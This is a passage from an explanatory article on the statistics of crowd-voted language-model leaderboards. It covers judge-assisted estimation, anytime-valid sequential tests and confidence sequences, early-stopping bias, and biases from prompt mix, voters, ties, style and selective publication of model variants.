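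The proof uses a pair on which people split the same way on every prompt, such as 60 to 40. The prompt then contains no clue to which answer a given person will prefer. Telling a 60 to 40 split from a 58 to 42 split requires human votes on that pair, because a judge fixed in advance can't distinguish them. If the pair's chance of selection at round t is 1/√t, it gets about 200 votes in the first 10,000 rounds and 2,000 in the first million. The total number of votes grows 100-fold, but the error for this pair falls by a factor of only about three, instead of the ten expected if it got a fixed share of the votes.

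The estimate can still converge, but more slowly. The only exception in the paper is a judge that reproduces every individual verdict, which is impossible when people disagree. PP-Rank therefore requires a minimum chance of selection for every pair.

### What PP-Rank saved in simulations

The main simulation used real answers from ten models to about 64,000 prompts. The judge label was the average score from ten judges, and a reward model supplied the "human" votes. Each trial had 10,000 of these votes and 30,000 further prompts with only judge labels. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true gap between two models' scores, for whichever pair had the worst coverage.

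| How the platform chose pairs | Votes without weights | PPI++ | Votes with weights | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the top five models | 40% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Mostly models with similar scores | 50% | 0% | 87% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| Triple weight for the top 30% | 72% | 17% | 88% | 88% |

Without weights, the intervals were reliable only under Arena's 2024 rule, which spreads votes almost evenly. Unweighted votes gave poor intervals in the last row, which resembles Arena's later practice, and this supports Arena's decision to reweight. PPI++ did even worse because it assumes that the pairs people judge are a random sample.

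PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error by 30% to 36% compared with weighted votes alone. When the platform favoured the top five, it recovered the exact order of all ten models in 36% of trials, up from 29%. Both recovery rates are low for 10,000 votes on only ten models.

Another experiment tested how often 10,000 votes were enough to establish which model was best. With even pairing, they were enough in 38% of trials. This rose to 52% when the platform concentrated on models that might still be the best, and to 74% when it also used the judge through PP-Rank. Uneven pairing therefore helped find the winner even though the weights added noise. But the votes came from a reward model, which always gives the same verdict on the same two answers, so they lacked the disagreement between people that limits how many human votes a judge can save.

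The cost saving of up to 53% mentioned earlier comes from a separate simulation with four artificial models, which were given real prices from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The platform chose the cheapest pair by default and showed the others only as often as necessary. With a judge, PP-Rank could show the expensive models less often and keep about the same precision, with the number of human votes still at 5,000.

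| Correlation between the judge's prediction and the true share of people who prefer an answer | Cost saved |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The saving falls quickly as the judge gets worse. The 53% saving requires a judge that predicts exactly what share of people would prefer each answer. Even a judge whose predictions have a correlation of 0.71 with that share saves only 14%.

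## When can the comparisons stop?

An evaluator can check the results after every comparison and stop as soon as one model is clearly better, but only with a test designed for repeated checking. Such tests save many comparisons when one model is much better than the other. In a close contest they can run for a long time, and the win rate measured when they stop is usually exaggerated.

### Why ordinary intervals fail

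If two models are equally good, a single check of the ordinary 95% interval will produce a false winner 5% of the time. An evaluator who checks repeatedly and stops as soon as the interval excludes 50% will get a false winner more often, because each further check is another chance for random variation to produce such an interval.

| Equally spaced checks | Chance of a false winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
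| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

With no limit on the number of votes, the chance approaches 100%, because the average keeps fluctuating around 50% and eventually lands at least 1.96 standard errors away.

Checking the results repeatedly causes more false claims when there are more models. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made a false claim in 3% to 4% of runs when the evaluator checked the results only once, at the end. When the evaluator checked 200 times, they made at least one false claim in 30% of runs with one statistical test and 51% with another.

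Stopping when an interval is narrow enough is a milder form of the same practice. *CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues) warns that the stated coverage can fail here too. The harm is small for win rates near 50%, because the interval's width then depends almost entirely on the number of votes. An interval reaches ±5 points after 385 votes if the observed win rate is 50% and after 369 if it is 60%.

An evaluator who can plan the checks can demand stronger evidence at each one. With five equally spaced checks, requiring 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 brings the total error back to 5%. This is called a Pocock design. The evaluator has to allow for about 23% more comparisons than with a single check, but often stops well before using them all. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue for sequential tests because a benchmark of fixed size is too large for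 some decisions and too small for others. However, a Pocock design doesn't allow unplanned checks.

### Evidence as a bet

With an e-process, the evaluator can check the results after every vote. The e-process tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets a fifth of their current wealth on model A in each comparison, at even odds. A win for A multiplies the wealth by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. After two wins, a loss and another win, the gambler has 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 × 1.2 = $1.38. The evaluator declares A better if the wealth ever reaches $20, which takes at least 17 wins.

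The threshold is 20 because this limits the error to 5%. If the models are equally good, the average multiplier is (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1, so the gambler's average wealth over many repetitions stays at one dollar. If A is worse, the average falls. No stopping rule can change this, because the next bet is always fair or unfavourable.

Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20 or after some maximum number of votes, whichever comes first. If a share f of all repetitions reached $20, they would contribute at least 20f dollars to the average. The other repetitions can't reduce this amount, because wealth never goes below zero. The average is at most one dollar, so f is at most 1/20. This bound holds for any maximum, however large, and is known as Ville's inequality, after a 1939 work by Jean Ville.

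To find out which of two models is better, the evaluator runs a second bet, on B, alongside the first. If A is better, only the bet on B can produce a wrong answer, so a threshold of 20 still limits the error to 5%. If the models are equal, either bet could produce a false winner, so the threshold has to be 40 to keep the same 5% limit.

The bets must also be fair given everything that came before. That fails if one annotator who likes short answers judges 100 pairs in a row, since the first few votes make the later ones predictable. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulations that a method which treats test items as independent can make too many false claims when scores within a conversation depend on each other. The paper's solution is to group dependent results into blocks. An evaluator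 could do the same with human votes by giving every annotator the same number of pairs and betting once on each annotator's average score, but eight annotators would then allow only eight bets.

### How long the bet takes

Wealth multiplies, so its logarithm adds. If A's true win rate is 60% and there are no ties, the average gain per comparison is

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.0201

Reaching 20 requires a total of ln 20 = 3.00, which takes about 150 comparisons on average.

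The same bet is useless for close contests. At a true win rate of 52%, the average gain is −0.012, so the wealth usually shrinks towards zero even though A is better. This happens whenever the win rate is below 55%. The fastest-growing bet for a win rate p multiplies wealth by 2p after a win and 2(1 − p) after a loss. For 52%, these multipliers are 1.04 and 0.96. The average gain is then only 0.0008 per comparison, and the wealth takes about 3,700 comparisons to reach 20.

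The last column of the next table gives the fixed samples from the earlier calculation, with 80% power at the 5% level.

| True win rate | Best multipliers | Average to reach 20 | Average to reach 40 | Fixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.20, 0.80 | 150 | 180 | 200 |
| 55% | 1.10, 0.90 | 600 | 740 | 780 |
| 53% | 1.06, 0.94 | 1,660 | 2,050 | 2,180 |
| 52% | 1.04, 0.96 | 3,700 | 4,600 | 4,900 |

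The numbers are similar, but the guarantees differ. The fixed sample protects against a false winner when the models are exactly equal, so it should be compared with a bet that uses a threshold of 40. It also misses a real lead 20% of the time, whereas a well-chosen bet eventually detects it. At a true win rate of 60%, half of the bets reach a threshold of 20 within about 120 comparisons, but about one in twenty takes more than 400. With a limit of 200 comparisons, the fixed sample detects the lead 80% of the time, while the bet with a threshold of 40 detects it only about two thirds of the time.

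Stopping early saves the most comparisons when the evaluator doesn't know how far apart the models are. An evaluator who wants to detect a 52% win rate has to plan for 4,900 comparisons. If the true rate is 60%, the cautious bet, with multipliers of 1.04 and 0.96, reaches the threshold of 40 after about 510 comparisons on average. If the models are equal, the bet will probably never reach the threshold, so the evaluator still needs to set a maximum number of comparisons. Stopping there without naming a winner does not affect the guarantee.

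The bet size can also change from one comparison to the next, as long as it depends only on earlier results. The starting dollar can also be divided among several gamblers with different bet sizes, and their combined wealth tracked. In one of Khosravi and Huo's simulations, six models had accuracies from 50% to 60%, and each gambler bet on one model answering more questions correctly than another. After 20,000 questions, a single bet size of 25% correctly ordered 7 of the 15 pairs, while a mixture of five sizes correctly ordered 14.

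### Intervals that stay valid

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each vote, that all contain the true win rate with a probability of at least 95%. To build one, the evaluator runs a separate bet against each possible win rate m. The wealth in each bet starts at 1, and each vote multiplies it by 1 + λ(z − m), where z is the vote's score and λ sets the size of the bet. If m is the true win rate, the bet is fair and its wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator discards m once it does. The remaining values form the interval.

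A similar construction, which averages over bets of every size in both directions, gives a simple formula for the distance from the observed win rate to either end of the interval after n votes:

√((n + r) × (ln((n + r)/r) + 2 ln 20)) / (2n)

The constant r, chosen in advance, sets the sample size at which the interval is most efficient. With r = 116, the interval reaches ±5 points after about 920 votes, compared with 385 for an ordinary interval. After 385 votes, it is still ±7.9 points. At 85 cents per vote, being able to check the results at any time costs an extra $455.

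An evaluator who wants to measure a win rate to a given precision and can fix the number of votes beforehand should therefore use an ordinary confidence interval and compute it once, after collecting all the votes.

### Why early winners look too strong

A run that stops as soon as A is clearly ahead tends to stop after a lucky streak. With the 1.2 and 0.8 multipliers and no ties, the observed win rate on reaching 20 depends only on how many votes it took, apart from a small overshoot:

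observed win rate = 0.550 + 7.39/n

| Votes when the bet stops | Observed win rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 70% |
| 100 | 62% |
| 200 | 59% |
| 400 | 57% |

These figures are the same whatever the true win rate is. If it is 60%, the average over all runs is about 63%.

The exaggeration is greater when the contest is close and the budget is limited. At a true win rate of 52%, the cautious bet reaches 20 within 1,000 votes in roughly 7% of runs. In all of those runs, the observed win rate is at least 54.7%, so A's lead looks more than twice as large as it is. An evaluator who published only the runs that produced a winner would overstate every result.

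The conclusion that A is better keeps its stated error rate, but the size of the lead has to be estimated separately. The evaluator can report the confidence sequence at the stopping time, which is wide but valid, or collect a fixed number of new votes after stopping and estimate the win rate from those alone. With new votes, a margin of ±5 points would take another 385, which would use up most of the votes saved by stopping early.

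### Ranking 46 models with early stopping

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues combined early stopping with sorting and prompt selection in November 2026. A sorting algorithm, such as quicksort or merge sort, chooses which two models to compare. Voting on that pair continues until one of two e-processes, one for each model, reaches its threshold. The algorithm then uses the winner to choose the next pair.

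A vote for a model multiplies its wealth by 2ν and the other model's by 2(1 − ν), where ν is the leader's win rate as estimated from earlier votes. The method also prefers prompts that are likely to provide evidence for the model that is ahead. If π is the share of people who prefer the leader on a prompt, the ideal chance of choosing that prompt is its normal chance times

(ν/(1 − ν))^π

divided by a constant that makes the chances add up to one. To keep the test valid for the original mix of prompts, the method multiplies both wealths by the importance weight, the prompt's normal chance divided by its actual chance. Doubling a prompt's chance therefore halves both wealths each time it comes up, so the extra evidence has to be worth that loss.

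If people prefer A 90% of the time on half the prompts and 30% on the other half, A's win rate is 60%. The ideal rule picks the prompts that favour A about 28% more often than the others and reduces the average number of comparisons from about 150 to 110. The rule requires π for every prompt. In practice, Gemini 3.6 Flash forecasts π from the text of the prompts and ten earlier results, without access to the models' answers. It lists the ten prompts most likely to separate the two models and gives a probability for each.

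With the right weights, a bad forecast makes the test slower but not less reliable. However, the published settings are hard to reconcile with those weights. The ten prompts on the shortlist share 99.9% of the probability, but they would share only 5% if all 200 prompts were equally likely. Choosing a shortlisted prompt would therefore multiply both wealths by about 0.05, while a vote can at most double one wealth, so neither could reach 20. The experiments presumably used different weights, in which case the 5% guarantee may not apply to them.

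#### Finding the better of two models

The first experiment compared this prompt selection with uniform sampling on individual pairs of models. It used recent human votes from Arena, an older collection of Arena votes called PPE, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4 instead of people.

| | Arena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with fewer samples than uniform | 57% ± 7 | 57% ± 3 | 59% ± 4 |
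| Correct winner | 92% | 86% | 97% |

Prompt selection was faster only slightly more than half the time, and on Arena the difference could easily be noise. Accuracy was lower on PPE because it has fewer than 100 votes per pair. Overall, forecasts from a statistical model trained on prompt embeddings did no better than uniform sampling.

The researchers also used the same Gemini forecasts for active testing, which prioritizes prompts that split people evenly. It beat uniform sampling in only 35% of trials on Arena and 41% on PPE, but in 68% on UltraFeedback. For the human votes in Arena and PPE, prompts with a predictable preference were therefore better for finding a winner.

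#### Ranking all the models

The second experiment ranked 46 models on Arena, 19 on PPE and 17 on UltraFeedback. The measure of quality was how often the ranking agreed with the votes, averaged over all pairs.

| | Arena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data used by quicksort | 9.7% | 21.8% | 6.8% |
| Agreement, quicksort | 61.0% | 59.3% | 74.7% |
| Agreement, Bradley–Terry on all data | 62.6% | 59.8% | 75.0% |
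| Agreement, random order | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

The full Bradley–Terry fit was slightly better everywhere, most clearly on Arena. No ranking could have done much better, since deciding every pair separately, without fitting the pairs into one ranking, would give 63.7% on Arena. The Arena and PPE votes contain many preference cycles.

Many pairs of models can change order even when agreement differs only slightly. Among ten PPE models, a version of the method that used merge sort put 10 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. For nine of those 10 pairs, even the full data weren't enough to tell which model was better.

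### What each part contributed

On the human-vote datasets, most of the reduction in comparisons came from sorting. Merge sort needs at most 213 of the 1,035 possible pairs to rank 46 models, or 21%. If every pair had the same number of votes, sorting alone would use up to 21% of the Arena data. With early stopping and random prompts, it used 15.2%. On PPE, the corresponding figures are 37% and 28.5%. On UltraFeedback, early stopping mattered more because the models were further apart, and the share fell from 40% to 14.6%.

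The next table shows quicksort with the other two parts added. An uneven error budget allows a higher chance of error on pairs that are hard to separate, where each decision takes many votes and a mistake does little harm. The method estimates the gap between two models from 20 pilot votes, which count towards the total.

| Error budget | Prompts | Arena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
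| 5% for every pair | Random | 15.6% | 28.4% | 14.5% |
| 5% for every pair | Chosen | 15.0% | 29.7% | 11.5% |
| Uneven | Random | 13.4% | 27.1% | 11.9% |
| Uneven | Chosen | 9.7% | 21.8% | 6.8% |

With a 5% error limit, choosing prompts made almost no difference on human votes. It helped much more with an uneven budget, perhaps because a looser limit requires only a few votes, so choosing the first few prompts well can be enough to reach a decision.

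But part of the gain from uneven budgets came from accepting more errors. The method allowed an error chance of up to 99% on a single pair, which amounts to declaring a winner at the first sign of a lead. With the same limit for every pair, equal to the average of the uneven ones, quicksort with chosen prompts used 11.1% of the Arena data and 22.3% of PPE. The looser average therefore explains most of the drop from 15.0% to 9.7% on Arena and nearly all of the drop on PPE. On UltraFeedback, the matched equal limit used 11.9%, so the drop there came from the unevenness itself.

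Even the strict version limits the chance of error only for each comparison, not for the whole sort. With 213 comparisons and a 5% error limit on each, as many as ten could be wrong on average. Limiting the chance of any error in the whole sort to 5% would require raising the threshold from 20 to about 4,260 and collecting about 2.8 times as many votes for each pair.

The method still appears to save money. The Arena ranking took about 9,100 votes, which would cost $7,700 in wages at the *HAL* rate. Choosing prompts with Gemini cost about $70 and saved about 3,200 votes, worth $2,700. These savings are estimates from replaying old votes, and they depend on the looser error limits.

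### Guarantees for a whole leaderboard

A public leaderboard compares many pairs of models at once, and readers can look at it on any day. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SERPANT, which limits the chance of ever making even one false claim across all pairs. It runs a separate e-process for each direction of every pair (A is better than B, and B is better than A) and divides the permitted error equally among them. For M models and a total error of 5%, the threshold for each e-process is 20 × M × (M − 1).

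The number of extra votes needed grows slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the threshold. The last column assumes a true win rate of 60% and the best bet.

| Models | Threshold | Average votes to settle one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 180 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 370 |
| 50 | 49,000 | 540 |
| 427 | 3.6 million | 750 |

A leaderboard of Arena's size would therefore need about four times as many votes per pair as a contest between two models. The number of pairs is the larger problem. If preferences have no cycles, SERPANT can infer that A beats C from A beating B and B beating C. It also uses a tournament to concentrate votes on the most useful pairs. Pairs it can't separate remain unranked, so the result may be a partial order.

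Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues gave SERPANT the same number of votes that their own method needed for a full ranking. SERPANT settled none of the pairs on Arena, 0.6% on PPE and 37% on UltraFeedback. This comparison is unfair to SERPANT. By their description, it divides the votes among all unsettled pairs, which on Arena means about nine votes each. Nine straight wins can raise a starting wealth of 1 to at most 512, but settling a pair requires 41,400 when there are 46 models. Their own method ranked every pair with so few votes because it tolerated many more errors.

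Khosravi and Huo's rank confidence sequences give each model a set of possible ranks. With probability at least 95%, every set contains its model's true rank at every moment. The method starts with all possible orderings, including ties, of which there are 13 for three models and 545,835 for eight. It tests each ordering using bets on the claims that the ordering contradicts. For example, the order A, B, C contradicts the claims that B is better than A, that C is better than A and that C is better than B. The method averages the wealths of the bets on those three claims and discards the ordering when the average reaches 20. If the ordering is true, all three bets are fair or unfavourable, so their average wealth is not expected to grow, and the chance of ever discarding the ordering is at most 5%. The leaderboard reports only what all the remaining orderings have in common.

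In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks, this method made a false claim in only 1.6% of runs. Its disadvantage against fixed-sample methods was largest early on. After a quarter of the questions on six benchmarks with answer keys, the share of pairs it had settled was up to eight percentage points lower than theirs. Halfway through, it matched or beat the strongest fixed-sample method on five benchmarks and was four points behind on the sixth.

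The method doesn't work on ordinary Arena votes, because it needs every model to have a score on the same questions, and because votes can form cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. An evaluator could use it by having people compare every model with the same baseline on the same prompts, so that each model's score is its win rate against the baseline. Each prompt would then require one human verdict per model, though the method allows the evaluator to stop testing some models early. In a test with 395 models on MMLU, dropping each model once it was clear whether it belonged to the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation.

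Narrower questions need still less data. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, test every set of K models that could be the best K and stop when only one set remains. They don't have to divide the allowed error rate among the sets, because the answer can be wrong only if the test has discarded the true set. To find the top five of 15 models on the same six benchmarks, their method needed 41% to 47% fewer questions than rank confidence sequences. The benchmarks used answer keys and automatic metrics, so the saving with human votes is unknown.

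## What can a precise win rate still get wrong?

A narrow confidence interval shows that an estimate is close to the win rate for one particular mix of prompts, voters and voting rules, but that mix may not be the one the evaluator cares about. Reweighting the votes can correct some of the resulting errors, and others require collecting votes differently. A few can't be corrected because people want different things.

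### The wrong prompts

Suppose that model A wins 70% of comparisons on coding prompts and 45% on all others. Its win rate is then

0.45 + 0.25 × (share of coding prompts)

which is 50% if a fifth of the prompts are about code and 60% if three fifths are. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, coding made up 26% of prompts in mid-2025. With that mix, A's win rate is 51.4%. Suppose a software company's staff ask about code 60% of the time. It could spend 9,600 comparisons measuring the 51.4% to within one point and still be almost nine points away from its own win rate. A judge or a better choice of prompts would only make the wrong number cheaper.

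Reweighting can correct this if every vote has a category label. Each coding vote would count 2.33 times (0.60/0.258) and every other vote 0.54 times. The result is less precise, with 1,000 reweighted votes giving about the same precision as 650 votes collected with the company's own mix. The labels also have to be right. A language model assigns Arena's categories, and when LMArena checked an older classifier against reference labels, only 57% of the prompts it had labelled "instruction following" belonged there. Its replacement reached 89%. Even with perfect labels, reweighting can't correct for differences between the coding questions Arena's visitors ask and the company's.

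The mix of prompts also changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. This matters for models that Arena has retired, because their votes all come from the older mix. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues shifted the votes from mostly one task to mostly the other. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. Reweighting old votes helps only if they include enough prompts of the newer kind.

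A win rate also depends on the earlier turns of the conversations. After voting on Arena, a user can continue with two new models, which both receive the winning answer as context. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's 2025 data came from these later rounds. Counting them lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. Gemini models did better when the previous answer came from another Gemini model.

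Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a similar effect in May 2026, when the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the earlier answers, and voters favoured the answer on the left. Arena added one term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model. But a single term for the company effect assumes that every company benefits equally, and the results for OpenAI's models in the 2025 data were mixed.

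### Careless voters and missing voters

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, give a simple model of careless voting. If people who read the answers prefer A with probability p, a voter with attentiveness η votes for A with probability

0.5 + η(p − 0.5)

A fully attentive voter has η = 1, and one who clicks at random has η = 0. If a tenth of all votes are random, a 60% win rate becomes 59%, and detecting A's lead takes about 23% more votes. If half are random, the win rate becomes 55%, and detecting the lead takes four times as many votes. Random voting therefore shrinks a lead but doesn't reverse it. On a leaderboard where scores are close, though, small changes can reorder models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) cites a case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models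 by up to five ranks.

The votes alone don't show how careless people were. A 60% win rate could come from attentive voters who prefer A 60% of the time, or from voters with η = 0.2 who would all prefer A if they paid attention. To separate these cases, Cai and Li have experts first judge a few dozen pairs to establish how often one model really beats the other. An algorithm then estimates each user's attentiveness from how closely their votes match that rate. The main version of the method assumes the rate is the same for all users, so a careful user with unusual tastes would look careless. Filtering out such users would make the remaining votes agree more than people really do. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Platforms also try to detect and remove deliberately false votes, which are a separate threat.

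People who never vote are harder to account for. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's users are disproportionately software developers, and that a set of 33,000 early conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. An evaluator who recruits voters by age and country, as Petrova and colleagues did, can reweight the votes to match a wider population. Outside researchers can't do this with Arena's public data, which don't identify the voters. Reweighting also assumes that the few older people who vote on such a site have the same preferences as the many who don't.

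### Groups that disagree

Even when it is representative of all users, an average win rate can be of little use to individual users. If half of users prefer model A to model B 80% of the time and the other half prefer it 20% of the time, A's win rate is 50%, but choosing between the models at random would serve both groups badly.

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue that Arena's ranking hides disagreements of this kind. They fitted separate Bradley–Terry rankings by language, language family and type of task, using about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Rankings by language had much wider gaps between models than the global ranking, while rankings by task did not. Grok 4, which was in the global top five, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

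The reported finding that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because another voter chose the opposite model in the same pair, is weaker evidence than it looks. This would happen even if everyone had the same tastes and the models were close. When people prefer A 64% of the time, the 36% of votes for B cancel an equal number for A, for a total of 72%.

The wide gaps within languages are better evidence, but a group could have as few as 50 votes across all 52 models, which can produce large gaps by chance. Random groups of votes had much smaller gaps. If those groups were equally small, this suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation.

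Moondra and colleagues propose publishing several rankings instead of one. They count a vote as covered if at least one of the rankings gave the winner a high enough probability. Five rankings covered 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. High coverage is fairly easy to achieve when only one ranking has to fit each vote, since a ranking and its exact reverse would between them favour the winner of every vote. Several rankings are useful only if people can tell in advance which one applies to them, as they can when the rankings are divided by language.

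Reweighting changes how much each group counts towards the average but doesn't remove the disagreement between groups. The remedy is to report each group's win rate separately, which takes about 385 votes per group for each pair of models to get an interval of ±5 points.

### When no order fits

Groups with different tastes can also produce a preference cycle, even if every voter is consistent. Suppose that three groups of equal size rank three models as follows:

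| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Consider three equal groups of voters comparing models A, B and C. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, so every possible ranking contradicts at least one majority. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three models the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Each prediction is off by about 17 percentage points, and collecting more votes makes it more precise without reducing this error.

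Giving one group more weight could break the cycle, but the evaluator would be deciding whose preferences matter more, not correcting an error. They can avoid the problem by reporting the win rate for each pair, or a separate ranking for each group.

It is unclear how often this happens with chat models. Some of the cycles Yuan and colleagues found in Arena's votes may be due to chance, because the observed win rates of three equally good models form a cycle about one time in four.

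### Length and formatting

Human voters, like model judges, respond to how an answer looks. This is a bias if the evaluator takes a high win rate as a sign of correct or useful content, but not if the evaluator wants to know which answer people prefer.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe Arena's attempt to separate the two, called style control. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

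log-odds that A beats B = ξ_A − ξ_B + Σ γd

The sum runs over four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. For each one, d is the difference between the two answers divided by their total, and the model estimates γ, the feature's effect on voters, from the votes. Dividing by the total makes the differences proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40.

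Length had by far the largest effect. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for emoji count and emotional tone.

The correction depends on assumptions that may not hold. An answer may be longer because it includes an explanation that also makes it better. The correction would then count some of that quality as an effect of length and leave it out of the chat model's score. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised experiments, in which people would see the same content at different lengths or with different formatting. The effects of style also vary by type of task. In August 2025, Arena returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard because style affected those votes differently.

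Style control doesn't address false statements that voters fail to notice. Reweighting the votes can't reveal these errors, so finding them requires checking the answers. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account.

### What a tie means

Scoring a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties depend more on the prompt than on how evenly matched the models are. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in three Arena datasets were ties. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity, such as questions with one right answer. The gap between the models' ratings made almost no difference. Even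 among the most unequal tenth of pairings, ties were only 4% to 11% less likely.

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues updated the models' ratings after each vote but ignored ties, which made up a third of the data. The resulting ratings predicted later votes, including ties, slightly better than ratings that used every vote, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms. Leaving out the same number of votes at random didn't help.

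Easy prompts therefore pull every win rate towards 50%. In the earlier example with 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties, adding 50 easy prompts that all end in ties lowers A's win rate from 55% to 53.3%, although neither model has changed.

A win rate also depends on the voting rules. The votes Arena began counting in May 2026 include no ties, because the site leaves out users who skip the question. If everyone who would have declared a tie skips instead, A's win rate rises from 55% to 60%, and its lead on the leaderboard doubles from 35 points to 70. Reweighting can't recover the missing ties. Evaluators can avoid the problem by offering everyone the same options and reporting wins, ties and losses separately. Separating "both are good" from "both are bad" also helps, since a score of 0.5 could mean either.

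### Publishing only the best variant

Selective publication can exaggerate a score even if every vote is honest. Singh and colleagues audited about 2 million Arena votes on 243 models and found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants before publishing the score of one. They identified 27 from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified anonymous models by asking each one who had made it.

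Suppose that a company tests N equally good variants and publishes the highest score. If σ is the standard error of each score, the published score is too high by an average of

σ × e

where e is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The next table gives the exaggeration in rating points, using a standard error of 347/√votes, which matches the width of Arena's published intervals.

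| Variants | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 3,000 each, plus 3,000 new votes for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 6 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 7 |

In its reply, Arena estimated an exaggeration of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. Eleven points is less than two percentage points of win rate, but the models in first and third place in November 2026 were only 14 points apart.

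Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, about 50 points from testing 20 variants. Their gains were larger mainly because their variants differed in quality. If the true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the expected gain from picking the highest observed score is e × √(σ² + τ²), and the share of that gain due to noise is σ²/(σ² + τ²). With 27 variants, 3,000 votes each and a τ of 20 points, the winner scores 42 points above the average variant, of which about 38 points are real and 4 are noise. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned response to the simulation, also distinguishes real gains from noise and argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

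The noise is modest and fades as new votes come in, as Arena rightly says, but a variant that is really better on Arena may only be better suited to Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell slightly. Arena objects that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and relies on a model judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

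A precise win rate may not apply to the publicly available version of a model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. The two scores were 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had an interval of about ±21, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise, as Arena pointed out. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

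Both sides have interests in this dispute. Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena earns money from model developers. The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, while Arena says it lets any developer test as many variants as its system can handle.

Better design can correct for selection, though reweighting can't. The simplest rule is to score the chosen variant only on votes collected after the choice, which removes the noise completely. Since September 2025, Arena has marked such scores as "preliminary" until a model has enough new votes. Publishing every variant's score, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would also show readers how many attempts a company made.

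### First places that depend on a few votes

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. They couldn't try every combination of votes, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the ranking to confirm that it had changed.

| Human votes | Deleted to change first place | Share |
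|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
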